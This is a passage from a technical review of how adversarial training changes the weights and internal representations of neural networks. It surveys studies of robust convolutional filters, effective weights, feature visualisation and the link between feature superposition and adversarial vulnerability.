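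After step 3 of the staged experiment, robust accuracy was 0%, although all the frozen layers came from a robust network. Allen-Zhu and Li examined layers as deep as the 29th, where only three convolutional layers are left to train. Robust early layers evidently do not protect the layers after them. This is compatible with both explanations of adversarial examples, since the later layers could be building dense mixtures of their own or picking out fragile patterns that the robust layers still let through. By contrast, when Loo and colleagues froze the features of an entire robust network and trained only a linear classifier on clean images, the classifier had 55% robust accuracy against PGD. Clean training seems to harm robustness when it can learn new features.

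### Rebuilding images from the filters

Purer filters should also be better building blocks for images. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to rebuild each of 100 images as a sum of as few filters as possible. They minimised

$$\|Wy-x\|_2^2+\lambda\|y\|_1$$

where $x$ is the image, $W$ contains the filters at every position, and $y$ is the list of amounts. The first term measures the error. The second is the sum of the absolute amounts, and it pushes most of them to zero. Filters from a clean-trained network already gave sparse reconstructions, and robust filters gave sparser ones. With the first layer of a robust AlexNet, on average about 4% of the amounts or fewer were non-zero.

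Allen-Zhu and Li then rebuilt adversarial changes from the same robust filters, after scaling the changes to have a mean and spread similar to those of real images. Changes that fool an ordinary network needed many more filters than changes that fool a robust one, though the filters could still express them with a reconstruction error below 0.00005. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as confirmation that attacks on ordinary networks are dense mixtures, but the evidence is weaker than that because any noisy image needs many smooth filters. The test also does not check whether the attack matches a component actually present in the network's weights.

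### Three thresholds in a digit classifier

The clearest description of robust weights comes from a network small enough to inspect by eye. Mądry and colleagues compared three classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained on adversarial examples with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 0.3, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The two adversarially trained classifiers differed only in their random starting weights.

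The first layer has 32 filters. Both robust networks use only three of them, and each of the three has a single non-zero weight. Such a filter cannot detect an edge or any other shape. It just rescales the image, and together with the constant and the ReLU it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

for each pixel $x$. This is a threshold. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. An attacker can raise a black background pixel from 0 to 0.3, but the output stays at zero. A white pixel at 1 can fall to 0.7, which lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.2 but does not switch it off. Since most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, three copies of the image with different thresholds keep nearly all the useful information.

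The same mechanism makes the best classifier robust in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, where a threshold discards patterns too weak to be real. Here the patterns are single pixels, and the network learned the thresholds from adversarial training alone.

The second layer is also fairly sparse, and its weights cover a wider range of values than in the ordinary network. Only the weights applied to the three active copies matter. In the output layer, the weights look much the same in all three networks, but the biases differ. In both robust networks, they vary a lot from digit to digit, and in nearly the same way. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack, so the network learns to predict them less readily.

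When networks were built by hand to have these properties, without adversarial training, PGD fooled them on every test image. Robust digit classifiers do have these thresholds, but copying the visible pattern is not enough to make a network robust.

### Smoother filters and fewer object detectors

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three networks on larger photographs. The attacks had an $\ell_2$ limit of 3. The paper measured the smoothness of filters by their total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. A filter that looks like static has a higher total variation than one that changes gradually.

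| Network | Mean total variation, ordinary | Mean total variation, robust | Robust accuracy of the robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 | 22.27% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 | 31.23% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 | 36.11% |

Two of the three networks became much smoother. ResNet-50 did not, although it is the most robust of the three, so smoothness on average cannot be necessary for robustness. Total variation also falls if all the weights shrink, so a lower value does not prove that the filters changed shape. In the first layer of AlexNet, at least, they did. Chen and colleagues paired each ordinary filter with the most similar robust one, and the robust filters look like smoothed versions of the ordinary ones. They are also less diverse. The ordinary network has edge detectors in many colours, while those in the robust network are often black and white.

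The smoother filters block noise. When Chen and colleagues added mild random noise to the images, the first-layer outputs of the robust AlexNet stayed about as smooth as before, while the noise passed through in the ordinary AlexNet. Most of the noise removal seems to happen in the early layers.

They also used Network Dissection to examine what the filters in each network respond to. This method compares where a filter is active in an image with regions that people have labelled, such as "dog", "sky" or "striped", and gives the filter the label that fits best. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the ordinary one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer filters labelled "dog" and 40 more labelled "sky" than the ordinary one. Its filters responded to 22.4 concepts each on average,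 compared with 26.1 in the ordinary network.

Although these networks have fewer object detectors, they rely more on the shapes of objects. On images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, the robust networks classified by shape about 67% of the time and the ordinary ones about 25%. Chen and colleagues switched off filters one at a time and found that those labelled as texture detectors also help to recognise shapes, so a single label is evidently only a rough description of what a filter does.

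A shift from dogs to sky looks more like replacement than purification. However, the ordinary and robust networks were trained separately, so the counts do not show that any particular neuron changed its role. Adversarial training from random weights may produce fewer neurons that respond to objects in the first place.

### Seventy-one public models

*Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) is the largest survey of robust filters. It compares 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, all built to withstand $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with ordinary networks of the same 13 designs. Both groups included networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

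They studied only filters of 3 by 3 weights, the most common size. A neuron deep in a network has one such grid for every output of the layer before, and Gavrikov and Keuper call each grid a filter and the whole stack a filterbank. A filterbank is therefore what this report calls a weight vector. They used three measures:

- **Sparsity** is the share of filters in a layer that do practically nothing. A filter counts as sparse if its largest weight is at most 1% of the largest weight in the layer.
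- **Diversity** is an entropy that is 0 if all the filters in a layer are variations on one pattern. It reaches its maximum of 0.954 if they vary equally in all nine possible ways, as random filters do.
- **Orthogonality** is 1 if all the filterbanks in a layer are perpendicular to each other, and 0 if they are all parallel.

The robust networks had fewer sparse filters than the ordinary ones, and their filters were more diverse and their filterbanks more orthogonal. Across the ordinary networks, a single pattern accounted for 67% of the variation between filters, while the variation in the robust networks was spread more evenly across patterns. The biggest differences were in the first layer and towards the end of the network. In the last layers, ordinary filters mostly resembled a simple blur, while robust ones had more structure.

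Purification would produce greater orthogonality. If clean training adds the same dense mixture to every neuron, all the weight vectors lean slightly in a common direction, and removing the mixture makes them closer to perpendicular. But in the running example, the shared mixture raises the cosine between two neurons by only about 0.02. Spare neurons that duplicate each other would also make the weights less orthogonal, and Gavrikov and Keuper favour an explanation of that kind. They suggest that ordinary training leaves part of a large network unused, and that adversarial training uses that part because the task is harder.

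Robust and ordinary networks differ less in their filter shapes on harder datasets. The difference, measured by a divergence that is 0 when the shapes do not differ, was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet. Ordinary ImageNet networks already have diverse filters with few idle ones, but they are not robust. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that filters that are good by these measures are not sufficient for robustness. The ImageNet comparison is less certain than the others because it includes few networks, and they are smaller and less robust. On CIFAR, many of the robust networks also trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts did not get, and this data could itself have improved the filters.

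### Sparser or less sparse?

Some researchers describe robust weights as sparser than ordinary ones, and others describe them as less sparse. Most of this contradiction arises because they counted different things.

| Study | Data and attack | What it counts | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | Non-zero weights in the early layers | Fewer |
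| Gavrikov and Keuper | CIFAR and ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | Filters whose weights are all near zero | Fewer |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | CIFAR-10, mainly $\ell_2$ | Filters needed to rebuild an image | Fewer |

Gavrikov and Keuper count only unused filters as sparse, so they would not count a filter with one large weight and many zeros, though it is sparse in the usual sense. They would count the 29 unused filters in the digit classifier, so that layer is extremely sparse by their measure too. The dataset explains this difference, because three thresholds are enough for black-and-white digits, while a network that classifies colour photographs needs far more of its filters.

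The effect of adversarial training on filters also depends on the layer. In the first layer, Gavrikov and Keuper found much the same thing as Mądry and colleagues. Almost all the robust networks have many filters there that take a weighted sum of a pixel's three colour values and ignore neighbouring pixels. Gavrikov and Keuper think these filters and the ReLU together act as thresholds, and they show that small attacks disappear from parts of the image after this layer. Chen and colleagues' finding that robust filters are less diverse also comes from the first layer, whereas the greater diversity in the larger survey comes mainly from deep layers.

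The norm that limits the attack probably also affects the shape of the filters. Suppose a filter should output 1 when nine neighbouring pixels all have the value 1. It could have a weight of 1 on a single pixel, or a weight of 1/9 on each of the nine. In both cases the absolute weights add up to 1, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move the output by $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ attacker can move it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is $\varepsilon$ for the first filter but only $\varepsilon/3$ for the second. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks therefore favours filters that spread their weight smoothly over neighbouring pixels, while training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks does not. This fits the evidence so far, in which the one-pixel filters appear in networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the smooth ones in networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. But the networks also differ in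 other ways, so the norm may not be the whole reason.

### Effective weights

Looking at filters is most informative in the first layer, where the inputs are pixels. A filter in layer 20 multiplies activations that have no obvious appearance. Even first-layer filters can be too small to show much, as in the ResNets that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on CIFAR-10, where they are only 3 by 3 pixels. But there is another way to describe what a deep network does in terms of pixels.

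For a given image, every ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function of the image. For a network with three layers of weights,

$$f(x)=W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1\,x+c$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are tables that keep the active neurons and delete the others, and $c$ is a constant. The product $W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1$ has one number for each pixel value. These numbers are the effective weights for that image, and they are exactly the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

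Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

At the input $(0.9,\,0.2)$ both neurons are active, so the effective weights are $2\cdot(1,-1)-(1,1)=(1,-3)$. At $(0.6,\,0.2)$ the second neuron is off, so the effective weights are $(2,-2)$, although the stored weights are the same.

For a very small change to the input, the network acts as a linear classifier with these weights, so the earlier formula for the margin applies with the effective weights in place of $w$. A larger change switches some neurons on or off, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. Researchers often plot the gradient of the loss instead of that of the output. The loss gradient combines the effective weights for the different classes in proportions that depend on the network's predicted probabilities.

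In an ordinary network, a picture of this gradient looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that in adversarially trained networks, it follows edges and other features that matter to people. Zhang and Zhu's *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported the same for three datasets, using gradients averaged over 100 noisy copies of each image. The robust networks' gradient maps were much sparser and mostly traced the outlines of objects, even when the researchers had replaced the textures in the image. The effective weights of robust networks are therefore sparse, although the survey of stored filters found fewer idle filters in these networks.

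Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images, but this does not explain why they depend more on outlines. Zhang and Zhu stopped clean training early to get a network about as accurate on clean images as the robust ones. They then tested all the networks on images with altered textures, counting only those whose original versions the network had classified correctly. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ordinary network classified 7.25% correctly, the undertrained one 7.16%, and a network trained at the 8/255 limit 18.81%. On Caltech-256, another set of photographs, the figures were 16.83%, 9.75% and 19.75%, so the gain over ordinary training was small.

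### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Effective weights describe the response to one particular image. Feature visualisation instead looks for the image that activates a neuron most strongly. It starts from random noise or a photograph and repeatedly adds to it the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered images to increase the activation of individual neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. With an ordinary network, the result usually looked meaningless or much like the starting image. With a robust network, each neuron produced a recognisable motif, such as "insect legs" or "long fish", whichever image they started from. The test photographs that activated these neurons most strongly contained the same things.

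They also took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its activations in that layer matched those of the second. An imperceptible change was enough for the ordinary network. In the robust network, the activations matched closely only when the change was far larger than the limit used in training, and by then the first photograph looked like the second.

Allen-Zhu and Li made similar pictures for the layers of their staged ResNet-34, using 2,000 gradient steps and a term that pulls the image towards plain grey or black. The pictures show the same neuron before and after adversarial training. In one example, a faint car hidden in noise became a clear car. The effect appeared in layers throughout the network and with all four attacks, and stronger attacks increased it. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that the dense mixtures have no visual meaning and spoil the pictures from clean-trained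 networks.

### What does a human-looking weight prove?

Recognisable pictures like these are further evidence that a network is robust, but they reveal little about how it became so, including whether adversarial training cleaned the neuron. This is because feature visualisation is nearly the same procedure as an attack. Both follow the gradient with respect to the pixels, the first to raise a neuron's activation and the second to raise the loss. In an ordinary network, the quickest way to raise either one is through a fragile pattern that people cannot see. If adversarial training has made such patterns ineffective, feature visualisation has to change something visible to raise the activation.

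This cannot be the full explanation, because the pictures lie far outside the limit used in training. The training objective doesn't require the network to behave sensibly that far from a photograph. Engstrom and colleagues make this point about their matching experiment, and it suggests that adversarial training changes what the network computes in general.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found such pictures with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by taking the most common answer over many noisy copies of the image. More robustness does not always make the pictures better. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares networks' gradients with the direction in which an image would become more typical of the data. The similarity rises with robustness up to an intermediate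 level and then falls. On small ImageNet images, the most robust networks were less accurate and had less human-like gradients.

The pictures also do not show whether adversarial training cleaned a neuron or replaced it, which depends on whether the recognisable pattern was already there after clean training. Allen-Zhu and Li note that pictures from clean-trained networks become meaningful if one searches for an image that excites the neuron even when shifted by a few pixels. This suggests that the pattern was there, with something fragile on top of it. But Engstrom and colleagues say that even with such aids, the neurons in the second-to-last layer of ordinary networks are scarcely recognisable. Perhaps purification describes some layers better than others. The cosine between the old and new weights is better evidence than the pictures, since it does not depend on what people can recognise.

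### Transformers

Nearly all of these measurements come from convolutional networks. Transformers, which are used in language models and many newer image classifiers, consist mostly of large weight matrices that cannot be viewed as small pictures. Recent studies of robust transformers have focused on how the network processes an input.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and each patch collects information from the others in proportions called attention weights. Despite their name, these are activations, because the network computes them separately for each image. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports that each patch draws on more of the others in an adversarially trained transformer than in a clean-trained one, and argues that this makes it harder for an attacker to control the result.

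Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, also found changes in attention, while the features extracted by a sparse autoencoder hardly changed. They trained on blurred or noisy images, with no attacker choosing the worst change, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial training in the sense used here. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, but training on blur did not help with noise.

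In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model, on a billion tokens of text. One copy was trained normally and the other adversarially, with a ten-step attack on the lists of numbers that represent the words. The attack raised the loss by 1.64 in the normally trained copy and by 0.36 in the adversarially trained one.

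Elimadi then looked for the connections that each copy needs to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Both copies do this correctly more than 99% of the time. The model has 32,491 connections between its parts. Elimadi ranked them by importance, kept the top ones, and fed the rest activations from a sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how many connections restored a given share of the model's preference for the right name.

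| Share restored | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The counts are rough because Elimadi tried only certain sizes, but the difference at the bottom is large. A similar difference appeared in the other robust models that passed the study's checks and with a second collection of text. Unlike the robust model, the ordinary model gets the last part of its performance from thousands of weak connections. This resembles the purification account, in which clean training adds many tiny contributions that adversarial training removes. But these contributions help with the task on unattacked text, while dense mixtures hardly help.

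Both copies started from the same weights, so it would be easy to compute the cosine between each neuron's weights in one copy and in the other, as Allen-Zhu and Li did for ResNet-34. Comparing them with the original model would also show how far ordinary training moves the weights over the same billion tokens, the control that the ResNet-34 experiment needs.

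## Does adversarial training reduce the overlap between features inside a network?

According to the feature purification account, networks are fragile because each neuron has picked up a little of every pattern. A layer could also be fragile because of superposition, which means that it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. An attacker can then change one feature by changing many others that overlap with it. If much of a network's fragility comes from superposition, adversarial training should reduce the overlap.

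### How one feature leaks into another

Suppose a layer's activation vector is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. The next layer can check for concept $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h=\sum_i a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The feature's own activation comes through unchanged because $v_j\cdot v_j=1$. The rest is interference from the other features, each of which contributes its activation multiplied by its overlap with $j$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

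Interference does little harm if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the example of three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to each other, so that every pair has an overlap of $-0.5$. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, which recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

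A neuron can also cancel interference by choosing weights that differ from $v_j$. The subtracting neuron did this for a feature and a distractor that overlap by 0.71, which made it more vulnerable. So overlap can reduce robustness even when there are no more features than dimensions. With more features than dimensions, no choice of weights can cancel all the interference. For 100 independent features with equal variance in 20 dimensions, even the best linear readout fails to recover 80% of their variance.

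There is also a limit to how far apart the directions can be. For $N$ features in $n$ dimensions, with $N>n$,

$$\sum_{i\ne j}(v_i\cdot v_j)^2\;\ge\;\frac{N(N-n)}{n}$$

The bound follows from a square table of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $N$, and at most $n$ of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least $N^2/n$, which it reaches when the $n$ eigenvalues are equal. The squared entries of the table have the same sum, so subtracting the $N$ ones on the diagonal gives the bound. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least 400, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.2 per pair.

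### Many small overlaps, one false detection

In a layer with 400 dimensions and 10,000 features, the bound implies that the typical overlap is at least 0.049. Suppose every overlap is either 0.05 or $-0.05$, with about half of each. An ordinary image activates ten features, each with strength 1. Their interference with an absent feature $j$ is typically about 0.16 and never more than 0.5. A neuron that reads feature $j$ and has a constant $b$ of $-0.5$ therefore correctly outputs zero.

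An attacker now adds 0.004 to each of the 5,000 features that overlap positively with $j$. The interference rises by $5{,}000\times0.004\times0.05=1$, as much as if concept $j$ had appeared at full strength. The neuron responds to a concept that isn't in the image, although no feature has changed by more than 0.4% of its normal strength. The total change has a length of 0.28, compared with 3.2 for the ten features of the ordinary image. A change of the same length to feature $j$ alone would have raised the readout by only 0.28. Later layers cannot easily correct the error either. If the 5,000 directions are random apart from their overlap with $v_j$, they add up to an activation vector with a cosine of about 0.96 to $v_j$, so the layer's output is nearly what it would be if the concept were present.

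In general, the best change of length $\varepsilon$ moves the readout by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (v_i\cdot v_j)^2}$$

which equals $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/n}$ when the overlaps are spread as evenly as possible. In the example this is $5\varepsilon$. Real attackers have less freedom, since they change pixels and may not be able to adjust each feature separately.

Elhage and colleagues were the first to connect superposition with adversarial examples in this way. Their toy network takes a list of features, most of them zero, compresses it into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$, and is trained to recover it with $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. The weights from all the inputs to the first output are $(1,0,0,0,\dots)$ without superposition, but look more like $(1,c,-c,c,\dots)$ with it, for some small $c$, and an attacker can use each of these small weights. More data would not remove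 this weakness, because the best solution for clean inputs uses superposition even with unlimited sparse data.

They tested this with $\ell_2$ changes whose size was a tenth of the average input length. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. The formula above predicts roughly this, because the toy network's loss is a squared error and the square of $\sqrt{N/n}$ is $N/n$.

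"Toy Models of Superposition" makes no firm claim about how much of real networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from superposition. If superposition does contribute, that would explain why robust networks perform worse on clean data, since a network that gives up superposition has to represent fewer features.

### Toy networks before and after adversarial training

Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but only attack vectors 80% as long as the input eliminated it. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of Goodfire followed this up in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using the same kind of network with 100 features and 20 hidden units.

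They first trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, ranging from every feature always being present to each being present 10% of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. With attacks constructed from the weights, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped once, where the networks had arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The overlap in these pairs is $-1$, so activating one feature can only push the other below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

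Gorton and Lewis describe this as controlling superposition, but they changed the data, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. They argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make attacks harder, because fewer ReLUs let a signal through. Their adversarially trained networks are a better check because each has an ordinary counterpart trained on equally sparse data.

These networks were trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, using a one-step attack whose size was a tenth of the input's length. They had fewer features per dimension than their ordinary counterparts and were less vulnerable to attack. In the pair that Gorton and Lewis examined most closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. An attack activated many interfering features at once in the ordinary network, but only about as many as a clean input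 did in the robust one.

However, the robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions must matter as well as the number of features. Yet the arrangements looked very similar before and after adversarial training.

The bound on total overlap helps to explain this. If a network keeps all 100 features at full length in 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least 400, however it arranges their directions. To get below 400, it has to shrink or drop some features. If it keeps only 30 at full length and drops the rest, the minimum is 15.

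In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi found that adversarially trained networks represented fewer features than ordinary networks of the same size at all four levels of sparsity tested. Elimadi then multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the values of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weakened features every time, while ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest settings.

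Elimadi identifies the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the match is loose because the network's task is to copy its input, so there are no labels for a feature to predict. The result is also nearly inevitable with these numbers. At the sparsest setting, about three strong features are active at a time, so a typical input has a length of about 9 and the attacker may change it by about 0.9. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or fake any of them, and the network loses little by ignoring them. Still, the experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce overlap by making the network ignore weak features, without separating the directions that remain.

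### Reading the attack from the weights

Stevinson and colleagues studied classification instead of copying. In their toy task, an input contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to compress the evidence into fewer numbers than there are classes, $h=W_e x$, and then compute a score $w_c\cdot h$ for each class. The researchers recalculated the correct answer after every attack, so an attack succeeded only if it changed the network's prediction without changing the correct answer.

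To turn class $s$ into class $t$, an attacker has to raise the score of $t$ relative to that of $s$. A change $\delta$ to the input raises the difference by $(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e\delta$. For a fixed $\ell_2$ length, this is largest when

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

If the network stores evidence for class $i$ along the direction $v_i$, the attacker should change that evidence in proportion to $v_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. Without overlap between features, this product is zero for every class other than $s$ and $t$, but overlap lets the attacker also benefit from changing the evidence for unrelated classes.

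Suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions, with $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$, and each class's score uses the same direction as its evidence. If $v_3=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, then $v_3\cdot(v_2-v_1)=0$, and an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If $v_3=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the product is $-1.41$, and the best attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2. Both networks use the same number of dimensions, so the attack depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on how tightly the network compresses.

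Attacks found by PGD closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. By itself, this match is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD follows the gradient and the formula is the gradient of a linear network, so the two should agree even without superposition. The formula does explain which inputs the attack will change and why.

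The better evidence comes from varying the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim for, so overlap may not explain all of the decline. With one dimension per class, the network learned perpendicular directions, and Stevinson and colleagues report no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts. That is hard to reconcile with the 92.0% in the table, since the networks were more than 95% accurate without an attack. But the trend is clear, and superposition is evidently enough to make a network vulnerable to attack.

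### When attacks transfer

The same experiments suggest why adversarial examples work on some networks and not others. Networks whose feature directions overlap differently have different best attacks. Rotating all the directions in a layer together leaves every dot product between them unchanged, so two networks that differ only by such a rotation have the same best attack.

Stevinson and colleagues changed how features overlapped by making inputs occur together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged seven classes in two dimensions at different angles, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When inputs came in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a circle, every network learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

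In the networks of Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, attacks are almost guaranteed to transfer because clean training pulls every neuron towards the same direction. Under superposition, attacks could transfer or not, depending on how the features are arranged. Networks would share weaknesses if the data determine the arrangement. If it depends on the random start, each network would have weaknesses of its own, like those Nakkiran found when he searched for attacks that don't transfer. No one has tested whether those attacks exploit accidental overlaps.

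The wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from attacked images because the attack contains an interfering combination of useful features. But suppose an attack makes one network classify a horse as a ship by slightly activating 5,000 features that happen to overlap with "ship" in that network. A new network that learns to call this combination "ship" will recognise real ships only if they also contain the combination. If the overlaps are accidental, there is no reason to expect real ships to contain it. The explanation works only if the overlaps reflect real similarities between classes, which makes it similar to saying that the data contain fragile but predictive patterns.

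### Narrowing one layer of a real classifier

Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition in a single layer, since nobody can set the amount in a whole image classifier. They trained vision transformers with an extra layer just before the class scores and varied its width. With ten classes, a width of 2 forces the class directions to overlap heavily, while a width of 10 lets them all fit without overlapping.

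To test the theory, they used the final weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. They then measured how PGD attacks changed those scores and correlated the changes with the predictions. The table combines their CIFAR-10 results for attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255.

| Width of the layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
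|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the weights. The correlation weakened as the layer widened. The same trend appeared on three other image datasets and with two other architectures. In ResNet-50s, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 while clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%, so poor accuracy in the narrow networks does not explain the drop.

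Some of the correlation, though, follows from the layer's width alone. In a layer of width 2, all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so a change that moves the image from "truck" towards "car" leaves little room for the other eight scores to vary. A layer of width 10 leaves much more room. A high correlation in a narrow layer therefore doesn't prove that the attack gained anything from the overlap.

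The last column of the table is more of a problem for the theory. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 cuts the average overlap by four-fifths, to about the level of ten directions spaced as far apart as possible. But accuracy under attack barely changes, and as a fraction of clean accuracy it falls from a fifth to less than a sixth.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that adversarial vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity. As the layer got wider, accuracy on images with blur, noise or weather effects rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed low. That is a fair point, but the figures also show that overlap in the final layer was not the reason these networks stayed fragile. Under attack, all four networks scored close to the bottom of the accuracy scale, so a weaker attack might have revealed a difference. The earlier layers, which nobody altered, could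 also contain a lot of superposition.

Superposition can also appear without a narrow layer. As Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty on large weights when training the transformer, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in its 384-dimensional activations fell from 29 to 6. The correlation with the predicted attack rose from 0.14 to 0.79, but this alone does not show that the networks became less robust.

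They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change. That weakness may be overlap between features in a network with too little room to keep them separate, and something else in another network. They did not study how adversarial training affects the overlap.

### Counting features in robust networks

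Gorton and Lewis tried to answer that question for real networks, using four ResNet18 image classifiers, one trained normally and three trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ attacks of size 1, 3 and 5. The networks' true features are unknown, so nobody can compute their overlaps. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. More superposition should make this harder, because there are more features to learn and the few active directions are easier to confuse.

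The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately when allowed 8, 16 or 32 active directions. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that those networks have less superposition, and say they cannot think of another explanation.

Another possible explanation is that robust networks keep less information about the image. If the activations of a robust layer varied along only ten dimensions, an autoencoder with 16 active directions could rebuild them almost perfectly, however much the underlying features overlapped. Removing noise would also make the activations easier to rebuild, because a sum of a few directions cannot reproduce noise well. Chen and colleagues found that the first layer of a robust AlexNet removes much of the noise. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations before training the autoencoders, but this only evens out their size. A network that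 represents fewer features has less superposition in one sense, but the remaining features may overlap just as much. Measuring separately how much information the activations carry would help distinguish lost information from reduced overlap.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active for clean and attacked images.

| Stage of the network | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
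|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

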